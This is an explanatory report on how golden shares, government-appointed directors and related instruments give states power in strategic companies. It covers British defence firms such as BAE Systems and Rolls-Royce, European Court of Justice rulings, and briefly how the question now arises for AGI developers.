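# Golden shares and government-appointed directors in strategically important companies

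## What is a golden share, and how else can a state hold power inside a company?

A golden share, usually a single share, gives its holder the right to block specified company decisions, however much of the capital it holds. The holder is nearly always a government. Britain pioneered the device in the 1980s, when it was selling off state industries, and the British government calls it a special share. Its face value is usually £1. Other states copied the idea, some by passing laws that gave them similar powers without a share. Governments have also kept or gained power inside companies by buying ordinary shares, appointing directors, signing contracts, legislating, and vetting foreign buyers.

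### The company law behind it

A company's shareholders elect a board of directors, which manages the business or hires executives to manage it. The company's constitution sets out who may decide what. This document is called the articles of association in Britain and the charter or certificate of incorporation in the United States.

Shareholders decide by voting, usually with one vote per share. Routine matters, such as electing or removing a director, need an ordinary resolution, which passes with more than half of the votes. More important matters, such as changing the articles (section 21 of the *Companies Act 2006*), need a special resolution, which requires at least 75% under section 283. Anyone with more than 25% of the votes can therefore block a change to the articles, and such a holding is called a blocking minority. In a poll at a meeting, only the votes cast count, so a smaller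 holding can be enough when some shareholders don't vote. If the holders of 80% of the shares vote, for example, a little over 20% of all shares is enough to block a change. The threshold can also differ between companies. Germany's special law on Volkswagen preserves a blocking minority of 20% for the state of Lower Saxony, according to *Golden Shares and New State Capitalism*, a briefing from the European Corporate Governance Institute.

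Directors owe their duties to the company, regardless of who appointed them. Section 172 of the *Companies Act 2006* requires directors to act in the way they honestly consider most likely to make the company succeed for the benefit of its shareholders as a whole, and to have regard to the long term, employees and suppliers, among other things. Hayleigh Southgate, of the law firm Russell-Cooke, explains that if a director breaches this duty, the right to sue belongs to the company and not to the shareholders. Section 173 requires directors to exercise independent judgment, though they may follow an agreement that the company has properly entered into, or act in a way that its constitution authorises. A minister who wanted an appointee to take instructions would have to rely on one of those two exceptions.

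One appointee among ten directors also has only one vote. Directors manage a company collectively. In *Re Spring Media Investments Limited* (2026), a case about a director who acted covertly, the court said, "The individual director cannot go it alone".

### How one share carries a veto

A government that sells a company can write into the company's articles that nobody may wind it up without a minister's consent. On its own, that clause gives the government little protection, because shareholders with 75% of the votes can delete it at their next meeting.

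A golden share relies on a rule that also protects ordinary investors. A company can issue several classes of share with different rights to dividends or votes, and the majority cannot remove one class's rights unless that class agrees. Section 125 of the *Companies Act 1985*, the law in force during most of the British privatisations, required the consent of three-quarters of the class, by value, unless the company's articles set their own rule. A golden share is the only share in its class, so its rights cannot be removed under this rule without its holder's consent.

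The articles of Rolls-Royce (2022), the engine maker, show how a golden share is drafted. They create one non-voting share of £1, which only a minister or someone acting for the Crown may hold. They then list other articles and provide that any change to one of these "shall be deemed to be a variation" of the £1 share's rights, as is a proposal to wind the company up voluntarily. Neither takes effect without the holder's written consent. The word "deemed" is essential because winding up a company ordinarily has little to do with the class rights of a £1 share. The article that contains the list is also on it, so even shareholders with 99% of the votes cannot remove the veto on their own.

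Lawyers call each decision on such a list a reserved matter. The board can settle some reserved matters without a shareholders' meeting, so the articles can forbid it to act on those until the holder consents. The special share in the telecoms company Cable and Wireless covered both shareholder and board decisions. According to Cable & Wireless' *Privatisation History*, the company needed the government's prior written consent to amend certain articles, wind itself up voluntarily, make a material disposal of assets, or create shares with different voting rights from the ordinary ones.

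A veto over changes to a company's articles can let the state stop a takeover even when it has no direct veto over takeovers. The articles of Jaguar, the car maker, limited any individual shareholding to 15%. A minister explained in *HC Deb 19 May 1986 vol 98 c43W* (1986), from Hansard, the official record of the British Parliament, that the government's share carried a veto over changes to that limit. Even with the support of every other shareholder, a bidder could not have lifted the limit without the trade secretary's consent. The defence company BAE Systems still has a limit of this kind, but only for foreign shareholders.

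Apart from the veto, the holder of a British special share has few rights. At Rolls-Royce the holder may attend shareholders' meetings and speak, but not vote, and has no share in the profits. If the company is wound up, the holder is first in line to get the £1 back. The holder can also require the company to redeem the share for £1 at any time. A minister told Parliament that special shares usually had a clause allowing this, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 06 December 1996 vol 286 c833W* (1996).

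### Blocking, knowing, appointing and directing

A state may want the power to block a company's decisions, to obtain information, to appoint people, or to direct what the company does. Most golden shares give it only the power to block. A minister with a veto can stop a company from selling a shipyard but cannot make it build a ship. The minister can still use the veto to bargain, since a company that badly wants consent may offer promises in return.

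A state that can only attend shareholders' meetings learns roughly what every other shareholder does, so it needs a board seat or a contract to learn more. In 2025 the shipbuilder Austal gave the Australian government rights to information, vetoes over its defence shipbuilding subsidiary, and an option to buy if control of the company changes hands. ECGI describes this as a "self-imposed" golden share, one that the company itself designed for protection.

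States routinely appoint directors to companies in which they are ordinary owners. In October 2025, UK Government Investments (UKGI), the British state's centre for corporate finance and governance, announced that Hannah Gray had become a shareholder non-executive director at the UK National Nuclear Laboratory (UKGI, 2025). Some golden shares also carry the right to appoint a director. The French version, the *action spécifique*, usually came with a government representative on the board, according to Bortolotti and Faccio's *Government Control of Privatized Firms* (2008). At the oil company Elf Aquitaine, this representative could block the sale of certain strategic assets, and at the defence electronics firm Thomson-CSF, the representative could veto any board resolution.

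To direct a company, a state normally needs a majority of the shares or a statute. An owner with more than half of the votes can replace the board, and Britain's standard-form articles let shareholders give the board a specific instruction by special resolution. Golden shares have seldom given a state this much power, although Bortolotti and Faccio found some in Turkey with powers so wide that they involved the government in everyday management.

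The table lists the main instruments. Investment screening, in the last row, is a legal power to review, block or attach conditions to investments, usually foreign ones, on security grounds.

| Instrument | Who holds it | What triggers it | What the holder can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden share | A minister or department, as shareholder | A proposal on a reserved matter | Refuse consent; occasionally appoint a director |
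| Ordinary stake | A ministry, a state fund or a state-owned company | Any shareholder vote | Block special resolutions with over 25% of the votes cast; choose the board with over 50% |
| Appointed director | A person whom the government picks | Any board decision | See board papers, argue, and cast one vote, subject to a director's duties to the company |
| Contract | The government, as a party | Whatever events the parties wrote down | Enforce promises, for example on information or an option to buy |
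| Statute | A minister or regulator | The conditions in the law | Whatever the legislature grants, up to direct orders |
| Investment screening | A minister or committee, such as the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) | A purchase of shares or assets, usually by a foreign buyer | Clear the purchase, attach conditions or block it |

An instrument's trigger matters as much as its powers. By ECGI's count, 24 of the 27 EU member states had a screening law by the end of 2024, but screening generally requires a deal. If the existing owners decide to close a plant or wind up the company, there may be no transaction to review. A golden share covers such decisions if its terms already list them.

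Ordinary stakes remain a very common way for a state to hold power. In Britain alone, UKGI's *UK Government Investments Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (2026) lists 24 organisations, with more than 126,000 employees, for which it acted as the government's shareholder representative. A state's stake can also be bigger than it looks, because the state may hold shares through other bodies it controls. Bortolotti and Faccio traced the owners of the airline Lufthansa at the end of 1996 and found that public authorities directly held 1.77% of the votes. Votes held through the state development bank, the railways, the post office bank and a holding company brought the total to 50.70%.

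### Where golden shares came from

Cable and Wireless issued its special share to the British government in November 1983, and Jaguar issued one in August 1984. In July 1985 Tony Blair asked the government which companies had such shares, and Margaret Thatcher's reply, in Hansard's *HC Deb 26 July 1985 vol 83 cc844-5W* (1985), named eight: Amersham International, British Aerospace, British Telecommunications, Britoil, Cable and Wireless, Enterprise Oil, Jaguar and the ferry operator Sealink. Gordon Brown asked again in 1987, and the answer in Hansard (1987) listed the same eight and four more: the airports company BAA, British Gas, Rolls-Royce, and Vickers Shipbuilding and Engineering.

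Jaguar seems out of place in this list, since luxury cars are not needed for national defence or electricity supply. The minister said in 1986 that the share protected the company from unwelcome bids "in its formative years", and it was to lapse at the end of 1990. Treasury officials called this the "fledgling industry" justification and distinguished it from the "strategic" one, which required a share with no end date.

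Ministers disagreed about which companies should have permanent golden shares and which should have temporary ones. HM Treasury's *Privatisation of National Engineering Laboratory* (1988) includes a brief for the chancellor, Nigel Lawson, ahead of a meeting on the sale of the electricity and water industries. Cecil Parkinson, the energy secretary, wanted permanent shares in every electricity company in England and Wales. Nicholas Ridley, who was in charge of water, saw no case for permanent shares in the water companies and might have accepted shares lasting two years. Lawson proposed permanent shares in the larger generating company, the grid and the two Scottish companies, and five-year shares in all the others. His official doubted that it mattered who owned a local electricity distributor, so long as its licence ensured that it was competently run, and called the choice between two years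 and five "essentially political".

The result was a compromise. A list in Hansard's *HC Deb 23 January 1995 vol 253 c18W* (1995) gives an expiry date of 31 March 1995 for the golden shares in the twelve regional electricity companies, but no expiry date for those in the grid and the two big English generators. PowerGen, the smaller generator, therefore had a permanent golden share, although Lawson had intended it not to have one.

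The government issued 51 golden shares in privatisations, of which 20 were left in late 1998, according to Hansard (1998). A Treasury answer reproduced by the website Parallel Parliament shows that the government held special shares in 11 companies by March 2014.

Continental governments also adopted golden shares, but often had to legislate to create them. Oxera's *Special rights of public authorities in privatised EU companies* (2005), a study for the European Commission, attributes this to differences in company law. British and Dutch law allowed a company to write special rights into its articles, while the law in other countries restricted or prohibited extra voting rights for particular shares. France used a privatisation act, and Belgium passed laws for individual gas and pipeline companies. In Italy, Spain and Portugal, the law gave the state special powers that were not attached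 to any share, but these were also called golden shares. The European Court of Justice later struck down most of the arrangements it reviewed.

This loose usage affects the statistics. Bortolotti and Faccio examined the prospectuses of 104 companies that governments in developed economies had privatised by the end of 1996, and reported golden shares in 62.5% of them. They counted any special state power and any limit in the company's charter on what other investors may own or vote. The state held special powers, such as a veto or a right to appoint directors, in only 39.4% of the companies, which is the better figure for golden shares in the strict sense. The same data suggest that governments use these devices partly as a substitute for owning shares. Ownership limits appeared in 18% of the companies where a government was still the largest shareholder and in 43% of the others.

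### Why the question now arises for AI

Several companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The leading AGI developers were never state-owned, so no government could keep a share when selling them. A state that wants a say in one must buy it, legislate for it or bargain for it, as the US government did in 2025 when it made a golden share in US Steel a condition of letting a Japanese company buy the firm. Some people have already proposed state stakes and board seats in AI developers. The older British lists would be a poor template because they cover takeovers, large asset sales and winding up. Much of the worry about AGI concerns what a company trains, releases or runs on its own computers, which managers can decide without a buyer or a shareholder vote.

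## How do the British government's special shares in defence firms work?

The British government keeps special shares in a few defence companies, mainly to stop foreign owners taking control of them. In a reply to MPs, printed in the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Foreign Involvement in the Defence Supply Chain* (2021), the government named BAE Systems, Rolls-Royce, QinetiQ and certain subsidiaries of Babcock International. BAE builds warships, submarines and combat aircraft. Rolls-Royce makes the nuclear propulsion units for submarines, QinetiQ grew out of the Ministry of Defence's research laboratories, and Babcock runs naval dockyards. The special share in BAE does little except protect a set of rules about foreigners in the company's articles of association.

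### What the BAE share protects

Under Article 11 of BAE Systems' *Articles of Association* (2025), only the business and trade secretary, a successor in that office or a nominee may hold the £1 share. The company needs the holder's written consent to change any of these provisions:

- the definitions of the special share, its holder and the "United Kingdom"
- Article 11 itself
- Article 33, which limits foreign shareholdings
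- the rules on the nationality of directors, their alternates and the chief executive

The list includes nothing else, so Article 11 gives the minister no veto over the sale of a business, the closure of a factory or the winding up of the company.

Apart from the veto, the minister has much the same rights as at Rolls-Royce. However, the minister may speak at a shareholders' meeting only when the meeting deals with a matter covered by Article 11, and may convert the share into one ordinary share instead of redeeming it.

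Article 11 provides a quicker way to relax the protected rules than amending them. With the minister's approval, the board can make regulations that suspend or modify the rules without a shareholder vote. These regulations can loosen the 15% limit on a foreign holding but not tighten it.

### Who counts as foreign

Article 33 calls British control of the company a "cardinal principle". It bars any foreign person from having an interest in shares that carry more than 15% of the votes. According to BAE Systems' *Notice of Annual General Meeting 2025* (2025), the company had just over 3 billion votes in March 2025, which put the limit at about 451 million. A foreign holder could exceed the limit without buying anything, because BAE has been buying back and cancelling its own shares. If the company cancelled a tenth of its shares, a 14% holding would become 15.6%.

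A person counts as foreign unless they hold British citizenship, British Overseas Territories citizenship or British Overseas citizenship. A company counts as foreign unless it is registered in the United Kingdom and run from there. Even then, it is foreign if foreigners hold more than 30% of its votes, or if a third or more of its directors are foreigners or habitually follow foreigners' instructions.

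Under this test, BAE's directors would have to treat a company with a board identical to BAE's own as a foreign shareholder. Going by the nationalities in the 2025 meeting notice, four of BAE's twelve directors were not British, which is exactly a third.

The limit also covers foreigners who act together, because of Article 33's definition of an "interest". The definition starts from the Financial Conduct Authority's rules on disclosing large shareholdings and adds any right, under an agreement, to control or influence how someone else votes or sells their shares. An informal understanding counts as an agreement if each side has committed itself to the other. Two foreign funds with 10% each would therefore exceed the limit only if they agreed to vote as a block. The definition leaves out some holders who pose little threat, such as underwriters (for three months), clearing houses and the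 trustees of British pension schemes.

### How BAE finds and sells excess shares

BAE's directors enforce the limit, and Article 33 gives the minister no part in the process. Anyone who wants to register as a shareholder must normally declare whether the shares will be foreign-held, and the company keeps a separate register of those that are. If the directors suspect that a share not on this register is foreign-held, they must ask its holder to show that it is not, usually within 21 days. If the answer does not satisfy them, they add the share to the register. If the directors resolve that they have made reasonable enquiries and still cannot tell whether a particular person has an interest in certain shares, the articles treat that person as having one.

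Once the directors believe a foreign person is over the 15% limit, they must serve a disposal notice on that person and on the registered holders of the shares. The notice allows at least 21 days to sell the excess. If the holders don't comply, the company sells the shares itself at the best price it can reasonably get and hands over the proceeds without interest. The directors don't have to give reasons, and under the articles nobody may challenge a sale "on any ground whatsoever".

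The loss of votes is probably the most effective part of this procedure. Shares carry no votes from the day a disposal notice is served, so a foreign holder cannot use them to influence the company while disputing the notice. The procedure's weakness is that it depends entirely on what the directors believe and how thoroughly they investigate.

### The nationality of the board

The chief executive, any executive chair and a majority of the directors must be British. If the company has both a non-executive chair and a non-executive deputy chair, at least one of them must be British. If British directors are no longer a majority, foreign directors lose their seats, normally the most recently appointed first, until the majority is restored.

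British directors must also make up more than half of those present and entitled to vote at a board meeting, of the members of any committee, and of those who sign a written resolution. Otherwise, a mostly British board could take a decision without a British majority when several British directors were away.

BAE relies on dual nationals to meet the majority rule. In March 2025, six of its twelve directors had only British nationality, and two more were both British and American. The articles require the majority to be British citizens but don't exclude people who are also citizens of another country. If the two dual nationals hadn't counted as British, the board would have been one British director short of a majority.

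The amendments of May 2025 left these provisions largely unchanged. BAE told its shareholders that it was making only very minor consistency changes to the provisions on the special share, British control and the board's nationality. A new rule allows a majority of the directors to pass a resolution in writing, but more than half of the signatories must still be British, and BAE cannot remove that requirement without the minister's consent. At the next annual meeting, in May 2026, BAE Systems (2026) proposed three special resolutions, on share issues, buybacks and notice periods, none of which changed the articles.

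### How the limits loosened

The original rules were much tighter. In January 1985 the government was preparing to sell its remaining shares in British Aerospace, as BAE was then called. The trade and industry secretary, Norman Tebbit, told Parliament that the company's articles limited total foreign shareholdings to 15% and required the directors to be British citizens (Hansard, 1985). Rolls-Royce had the same 15% limit when the government sold it in 1987.

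This kind of cap on total foreign ownership counts a foreign pension fund's 1% stake the same as a foreign rival's. Foreign investors soon reached the limit and some had to sell their shares, according to The Independent's *Rolls-Royce and BAe boosted as Battle lifts foreign ceiling*.

The European Commission was also unhappy that the cap at Rolls-Royce kept out investors from other member states. In February 1989 the government was still defending the cap under article 223 of the European Community treaty, which allowed states to protect their essential security interests (Hansard, 1989). By August the government had decided to raise the limit to 29.5% at both companies. Douglas Hogg, a junior minister, said this was because of the Commission's concern and the companies' own wish for a higher limit "given the international nature of their business" (Hansard, 1989).

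Nicholas Ridley, who held the shares in 1989 after moving to the trade department, was not keen on them. He told MPs that special shares could force a minister into a choice that people might call biased (Hansard, 1989).

The companies continued to press for change, and by early 1997 both wanted the government to abolish the cap altogether on the ground that it held them back in international markets, according to Hansard (1997). In March 1998 ministers instead raised it to 49.5% and added a limit of 15% on any single foreign shareholder. John Battle, the minister responsible, said in Hansard (1998) that the aim was to make the companies more competitive by giving them more commercial freedom. A department spokeswoman told The Independent that the individual limit was necessary because, under a 49.5% cap alone, one foreign shareholder could have gained effective control. The limit on individual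 foreign shareholders, now the central rule in Article 33, was therefore introduced as a safeguard when the government relaxed the overall cap.

Four years later fore

ign shareholders had nearly reached the new cap too, holding 48.79% of BAE on 25 March 2002 (BAE Systems, 2002). The next day the trade secretary, Patricia Hewitt, announced that she would let both companies remove the cap and keep only the 15% limit on individual holders and groups (Hansard, 2002). The companies had asked for this. According to IndustryWeek's *Britain Lifts Foreign Ownership Limits On BAE, Rolls Royce*, they had complained that the cap would stop foreigners from buying more of their stock and so damage their share prices. BAE's chairman, Sir Richard Evans, said the decision reflected the company's growth into "a more global business".

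The change came only just in time. BAE's shareholders were due to vote on it on 3 May, and foreign holdings had reached 49.86% by 29 April, according to BAE Systems' *Level of Foreign-held Shares* (2002). The old articles required the company to send notices to foreign shareholders once foreign holdings exceeded the cap, and nobody could vote the shares covered by a notice at the meeting to abolish the cap.

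Hewitt also replaced BAE's rule that all executive directors must be British with the present requirement that a majority of the board, including the chief executive and any executive chair, be British. In addition, she gave up the government's right to appoint its own director to BAE's board, known as the Government Director. She told Parliament that the remaining provisions ensured that neither company could fall under foreign control, but she offered no separate reason for giving up the seat. This was a loss, at least on paper, because the special share does not let the minister see what the board is discussing.

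The cap on total foreign holdings seems to have risen with foreign demand for the shares. Whenever foreign holdings approached the cap, the companies asked for a higher one and ministers eventually agreed. Even a minor consent that Hogg reported in Hansard (1990) made foreign investment easier, by letting Rolls-Royce set up a programme of depositary receipts, certificates through which foreign investors could more easily buy an interest in its shares.

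In 1985, "British control" meant that British investors owned at least 85% of the company. Since 2002 it has meant that no single foreign shareholder may dominate and that most directors are British. Seven unrelated foreign investors with a little over 14% each could now own all of BAE without breaking any rule. The current rules make sense if the danger is a foreign government or competitor giving the company orders, because scattered investors can't easily do that. They do nothing to keep the profits or the investment decisions in British hands.

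### Rolls-Royce, QinetiQ and the dockyards

Rolls-Royce has the same 15% limit, and Hewitt's decision gave it almost the same board rules. Until 2002 three-quarters of its directors had to be British. The main difference is that its special share also covers assets. Under Article 18, the board may not sell a "material" part of the group or of its nuclear business without the minister's prior written consent. The nuclear business covers designing, making, selling and supporting nuclear propulsion units for submarines and the cores of those units.

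A part is material if it accounts for at least 25% of the net assets or of the average profits over three financial periods, or if the sale price is at least 25% of the net assets. Connected sales count together, so Rolls-Royce cannot avoid the threshold by selling the business in slices as parts of one plan. Issuing new shares in a subsidiary counts as a disposal if Rolls-Royce loses control as a result. If Rolls-Royce loses control of a nuclear subsidiary, the subsidiary's entire value counts, even if Rolls-Royce keeps a minority stake. The minister can have the auditors settle the figures. However, the clause does not cover an isolated sale of a fifth of the nuclear business.

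While seeking a private partner that might take a small majority of QinetiQ, the government considered whether it needed to keep ordinary shares as well as a special share. Lewis Moonie, a defence minister, told Parliament that a single special share could provide all the rights needed to protect defence and security interests, without any further equity (Hansard, 2002).

In its 2021 reply to the Defence Committee, the government said that special shares in defence firms typically let ministers limit how much a single foreign holder or group can own, restrict disposals and control the nationality of directors. A footnote also mentioned the power to require "an effective compliance system". Not every share includes all these powers, and the one in BAE covers neither disposals nor compliance.

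At Babcock the special shares are in subsidiaries. A list in Hansard (2003) includes the companies that run the Rosyth and Devonport dockyards, both now part of Babcock. Holding a share in the dockyard company means the state keeps its rights there if the parent's ownership changes. BAE once had special shares in both its parent company and a subsidiary, BAES (Marine). In 2003 the trade secretary was responsible for the first and the defence secretary for the second. The 2021 reply did not mention the BAES (Marine) share, but it gave its list only as examples.

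The table sets out the four cases. For QinetiQ and the dockyards, the department is the one on the 2003 list.

| Company | What the special share protects | Responsible department |
|---|---|---|
| BAE Systems | 15% limit on any foreign holder or group; British chief executive and board majority | Business and Trade |
| Rolls-Royce | The same limit and a British board majority; consent to winding up and to the sale of 25% or more of the group or its submarine nuclear business | Business and Trade |
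| QinetiQ | Defence and security interests, through rights of the kind described in 2021 | Defence |
| Babcock's dockyard companies at Rosyth and Devonport | Rights of the kind described in 2021 | Defence |

### What ministers cannot do with the share

The minister who holds BAE's special share can use it to insist on the nationality of appointees, but has no other say over appointments and so cannot choose who runs the shipyard. Nor can the minister use the share to order a submarine or set its price.

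The minister also cannot use the special share to keep work in Britain. In 2019 BAE made 43% of its sales in the United States and 19% in the United Kingdom, according to the government's reply to the House of Commons Defence Committee, and most of its employees were overseas. This is consistent with Article 33, which covers who owns and directs the company, not where it operates.

The committee had complained of the Ministry of Defence's "relative indifference" when General Electric considered moving a factory out of Rugby. The factory made equipment for the navy's Type 26 frigates. The government denied the charge and said it had worked hard, in complex negotiations, to keep the work in Rugby, where it stayed. A special share on BAE's terms would not have let ministers veto the move, because moving a factory changes neither a company's shareholders nor its articles. But even without a share,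 ministers have influence as customers and regulators, since they place the orders, control exports and decide who may see classified information.

The BAE share is most useful against a foreign takeover. The minister Jacqui Smith told Parliament that the government would use the share to protect essential security interests if anyone made an approach for the company (Hansard, 2003). A foreign bidder cannot hold more than 15% of the company unless the government agrees to relax the rules. The same issue arose when BAE tried and failed to merge with EADS, the parent of Airbus, in 2012. The share does not help against a bidder that counts as British under Article 33, so ministers would have to rely on other law, such as the National Security and Investment Act 2021.

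### Should the rules distinguish friends from rivals?

In February 2021 the Defence Committee recommended that the Ministry of Defence publish a list of friendly countries and bar investors from all others, including China and Russia, from the defence supply chain. It also thought the ministry had been wrong to accept Chinese purchases of British suppliers.

The government rejected the list that April, preferring to judge each case on the buyer, the target company and the target's work. It argued that an investor's apparent home is an incomplete guide to the risk, and that a hostile state could buy through a company in a country on the list. The second argument is good against a crude list, but weaker against one backed by proper checks on who ultimately owns the buyer. BAE's articles already require some checks of this kind, since they cover anyone with an interest in the shares as well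 as the registered holder.

BAE's 15% limit doesn't distinguish between countries either, so an American pension fund and a Chinese state company face the same ceiling. If a minister wanted to let an American investor exceed the limit, the board could make a regulation for that one case and the minister could approve it.

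## Why did the European Court of Justice strike down most golden shares?

The European Court of Justice struck down most golden shares because they could deter investors from other EU countries and let ministers use them more or less as they liked. According to ECGI, the Court gave 18 rulings on golden shares between 2000 and 2013 and upheld only two arrangements. The leading cases began when the European Commission, the EU's executive, sued a member state for breaking the EU treaties.

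### Why a veto counts as a restriction

The treaties ban "all restrictions on the movement of capital" between member states. The ban is now in Article 63 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, but it had different article numbers when the Court decided these cases. Buying shares counts as a movement of capital, whether the buyer wants a say in running the company or only a financial return.

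In *Commission v Netherlands* (2006), a case about the telecoms company KPN and the postal company TPG, the European Court of Justice explained why a golden share restricts investment even though it doesn't stop anyone from buying ordinary shares. An investor who buys a large holding to influence a company gets less influence than the holding would normally bring, because the government can overrule the other shareholders. A small investor who only wants a return risks a fall in the share price if the government refuses a decision that the company considers profitable.

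The Dutch government replied that its special shares had not discouraged anybody. For the Court, a real risk of the state blocking decisions in the company's economic interest was enough, without evidence that an investor had stayed away.

A golden share can breach the treaty even if it treats all nationalities alike. In *Commission v France* (2002), France defended its golden share in the oil company Elf Aquitaine by arguing that it applied equally to French and foreign shareholders. The Court rejected this defence because the treaty bans restrictions in general, not only unequal treatment.

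### The test a golden share has to pass

The Court accepted that a state may have good reasons to keep some influence over a privatised company that provides public or strategic services. A golden share can therefore be lawful even though it restricts investment. The judgments don't always take the questions in the same order, but the test comes down to these steps:

1. Could the state's right deter investors from other member states? If it could, it is a restriction, and the government has to justify it.
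2. Does the right serve a legitimate public interest? Energy supplies in a crisis qualify, and so does a universal postal service. A government that relies on public security must point to a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society.
3. Is the right suitable, meaning that it would actually help to protect that interest?
4. Is it proportionate? It fails if it goes further than necessary, for instance because a milder measure would work as well.
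5. Does it give legal certainty? Investors must be able to find out beforehand when the state may use the right, and anyone affected must be able to challenge its use in court.

Some governments failed at the second step. Spain had kept a right to approve major decisions at several privatised companies, including the tobacco company Tabacalera and the banking group Argentaria. According to the Court's press release, *The Court finds against the Spanish and United Kingdom rules* (2003), neither company existed to provide public services, so Spain could not rely on the need to keep such services going. Spain had a legitimate interest in oil, electricity and telecoms, but its rules for those sectors failed on proportionality and legal certainty.

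Governments also cited a treaty article that preserves each state's system of property ownership. The Court held that this article did not exempt states' privileges as shareholders from the rules on free movement of capital.

### Why Elf's golden share failed and Belgium's survived

On 4 June 2002 the Court decided three cases together. Portugal lost over laws that, according to a press release from the Court, limited foreign holdings in privatised companies and required the finance minister's permission for any holding above 10%. France also lost, but Belgium won, although both had defended their golden shares in energy companies as a way to secure supplies in a crisis.

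Under a 1993 decree, investors needed advance approval from the French minister for economic affairs to hold more than a tenth, a fifth or a third of Elf's capital or votes. They needed approval again after a change of control or if they began acting with others. The state could also oppose the sale of majority stakes in four subsidiaries, including Elf-Gabon and Elf-Congo, or the use of those stakes as security for a loan. France argued that in a serious crisis it would have to requisition Elf's crude oil reserves abroad, and that it could do this only if the company's decision-making centre stayed in France.

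The Court accepted the decree's aim but rejected its method because the only condition was a general reference to protecting the national interest. Someone planning to buy 15% of Elf could not know what would lead the minister to refuse. During the dispute, France offered to require approval only for purchases that might disrupt petroleum supplies. The Commission thought this inadequate, and the Court ruled on the decree that was in force. The news service Agence Europe observed at the time that the ruling condemned only some forms of golden share.

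Belgium had golden shares in the pipeline company Société nationale de transport par canalisations (SNTC) and the gas company Distrigaz. Each company had to notify the energy minister before it sold its strategic assets, used them as security or changed their use. The minister then had 21 days to object. The minister could also appoint two non-voting representatives to each board. If they thought a board decision went against the country's energy policy, they had four working days to ask the minister to annul it. Their request suspended the decision, which became final unless the minister annulled it within eight working days.

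In *Commission v Belgium* (2002) the Court gave several reasons for upholding this scheme:

- The companies did not need permission. They could go ahead unless the minister took the initiative and objected.
- The minister had to meet strict deadlines.
- The powers covered only strategic assets, such as the pipeline network, and management decisions about those assets.
- The minister could intervene only if the aims of energy policy were under threat.
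- The minister had to give formal reasons, and a court could review them.

A government that copied only one of these features would probably still lose. France's power over the four subsidiaries, like Belgium's, was a right to object after the event, but the Court struck it down because the decree set no conditions for using it. Belgium's wording wasn't very precise either. The minister could object to anything that harmed "the national interest in the energy sector", which is narrower than France's "national interest" but still allows considerable discretion. The combination of a narrow subject, short deadlines and court supervision seems to have mattered more than the wording.

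Belgium also benefited from a weak case against it. The Commission had not contradicted the Belgian government's statements that the minister had to give reasons and that the courts could review them, so the Court relied on those statements. The Commission had suggested that planning, long-term supply contracts or licences would restrict investors less. The Court replied that these might not allow a quick enough response in an emergency, and that detailed standards for gas companies could be more restrictive than a limited right to object.

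### Vetoes written into a company's articles

Britain and the Netherlands instead argued that their golden shares were ordinary company law, so the ban on restricting capital movements did not apply. The special rights were in the companies' articles of association, and private companies also create classes of share with different rights.

In the British case, the government held a special share in the airports company BAA that let it veto winding up the company or disposing of an airport. BAA's articles also stopped anyone, British or foreign, from acquiring more than 15% of the voting shares. Britain relied entirely on the company-law argument. It told the Court that it did not wish to plead any public interest, although keeping airports open might have been a reasonable one. The Court rejected the company-law argument in May 2003 and had no other justification to consider.

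According to a Commission statement, *Vrij verkeer van kapitaal*, the Court found that the restrictions did not come from the normal operation of company law, because Britain had acted as a public authority. The terms of the share support this view, since only a minister could hold it, according to the Law Gazette's *Golden shares*, and private investors don't usually set that condition.

In September 2003 the British government announced that it would redeem the share, but the 15% limit was in a separate article and could outlast the share. The Commission complained that it had heard nothing about changes to that article, and it closed the case only in October 2004 (European Commission, 2004).

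Spain argued that its powers would last only ten years, but the Court held that a temporary restriction was still a breach. The same reasoning would have applied to Britain's "fledgling industry" shares, such as the one in Jaguar, if they had come before the Court.

The Dutch vetoes were broader than BAA's. KPN and TPG needed the state's approval to issue shares, buy back more than 1% of their ordinary shares, merge, split up or dissolve. The Court held that the vetoes were state measures even though they were in the companies' articles of association, because the state had decided to put them there while privatising the companies.

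The Dutch state had tried to make its vetoes less threatening by signing an agreement with both companies. It promised to use the KPN share only if its interests as a major shareholder required it, and the TPG share only for that reason or to protect the universal postal service. It also promised not to shield either company from a hostile takeover.

The Court ruled against the shares despite these promises. The government named no public interest that the KPN share protected. It had a legitimate interest in TPG, the only company then able to provide the postal service that Dutch law required, but its vetoes also covered TPG's other activities. The government did not have to follow any precise criterion or give reasons for a refusal, which the Court said made effective judicial review impossible. The state had sold the KPN share back to the company in December 2005, but the Court assessed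 the position as it stood in April 2003, when the Commission's deadline for changing the rules expired.

Portugal failed at the suitability step as well. It held 500 golden shares in Portugal Telecom, according to Agence Europe (2010). It had just used them to veto the sale of the company's stake in the Brazilian operator Vivo when the Court ruled against it in July 2010. Portugal had justified the shares on grounds of public security, but Telecompaper's *EU court rules govt's golden shares in PT illegal* reported that the government had not explained how they would prevent a threat. Neither the privatisation laws nor the company's articles set out when the state could use its powers.

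### How Lower Saxony kept its veto at Volkswagen

When Germany privatised Volkswagen in 1960, the federal government and the state of Lower Saxony each kept 20% of the capital. Neither held a golden share in the strict sense, but a special law, the Volkswagen law, gave them more influence than a 20% stake would normally bring. The Commission challenged three of the law's provisions: a limit on voting rights, a higher majority for important decisions, and reserved seats on the supervisory board, which oversees the company's executives.

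Under the voting limit, no shareholder could cast votes for more than 20% of Volkswagen's capital. Suppose a bidder had bought 51% of the company, Lower Saxony still held 20%, and small investors owned the other 29%. For every 100 shares, the bidder could have cast 20 votes, Lower Saxony 20 and the small investors 29. The bidder would have owned most of the company but had only 20 of the 69 votes, or about 29%.

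The Volkswagen law gave Lower Saxony a veto by raising the majority required for the most important resolutions from the usual 75% to more than 80% of the shares represented at a meeting. A shareholder with exactly 20% of those shares could therefore block a resolution.

The lower threshold made a difference only at well-attended meetings. When the holders of 90% of the capital attended, Lower Saxony had about 22% of the shares represented, too few for a veto under ordinary German law. When the holders of 70% attended, it had almost 29%, which would have been enough under ordinary law.

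The Volkswagen Law also allowed the federal government and Lower Saxony to appoint two members each to the supervisory board. According to the Court's press release, *The Volkswagen Law restricts the free movement of capital* (2007), ordinary company law would have entitled them to at most three in total. The Volkswagen Law required them to hold shares but set no minimum, so they could have kept all four seats with one share each.

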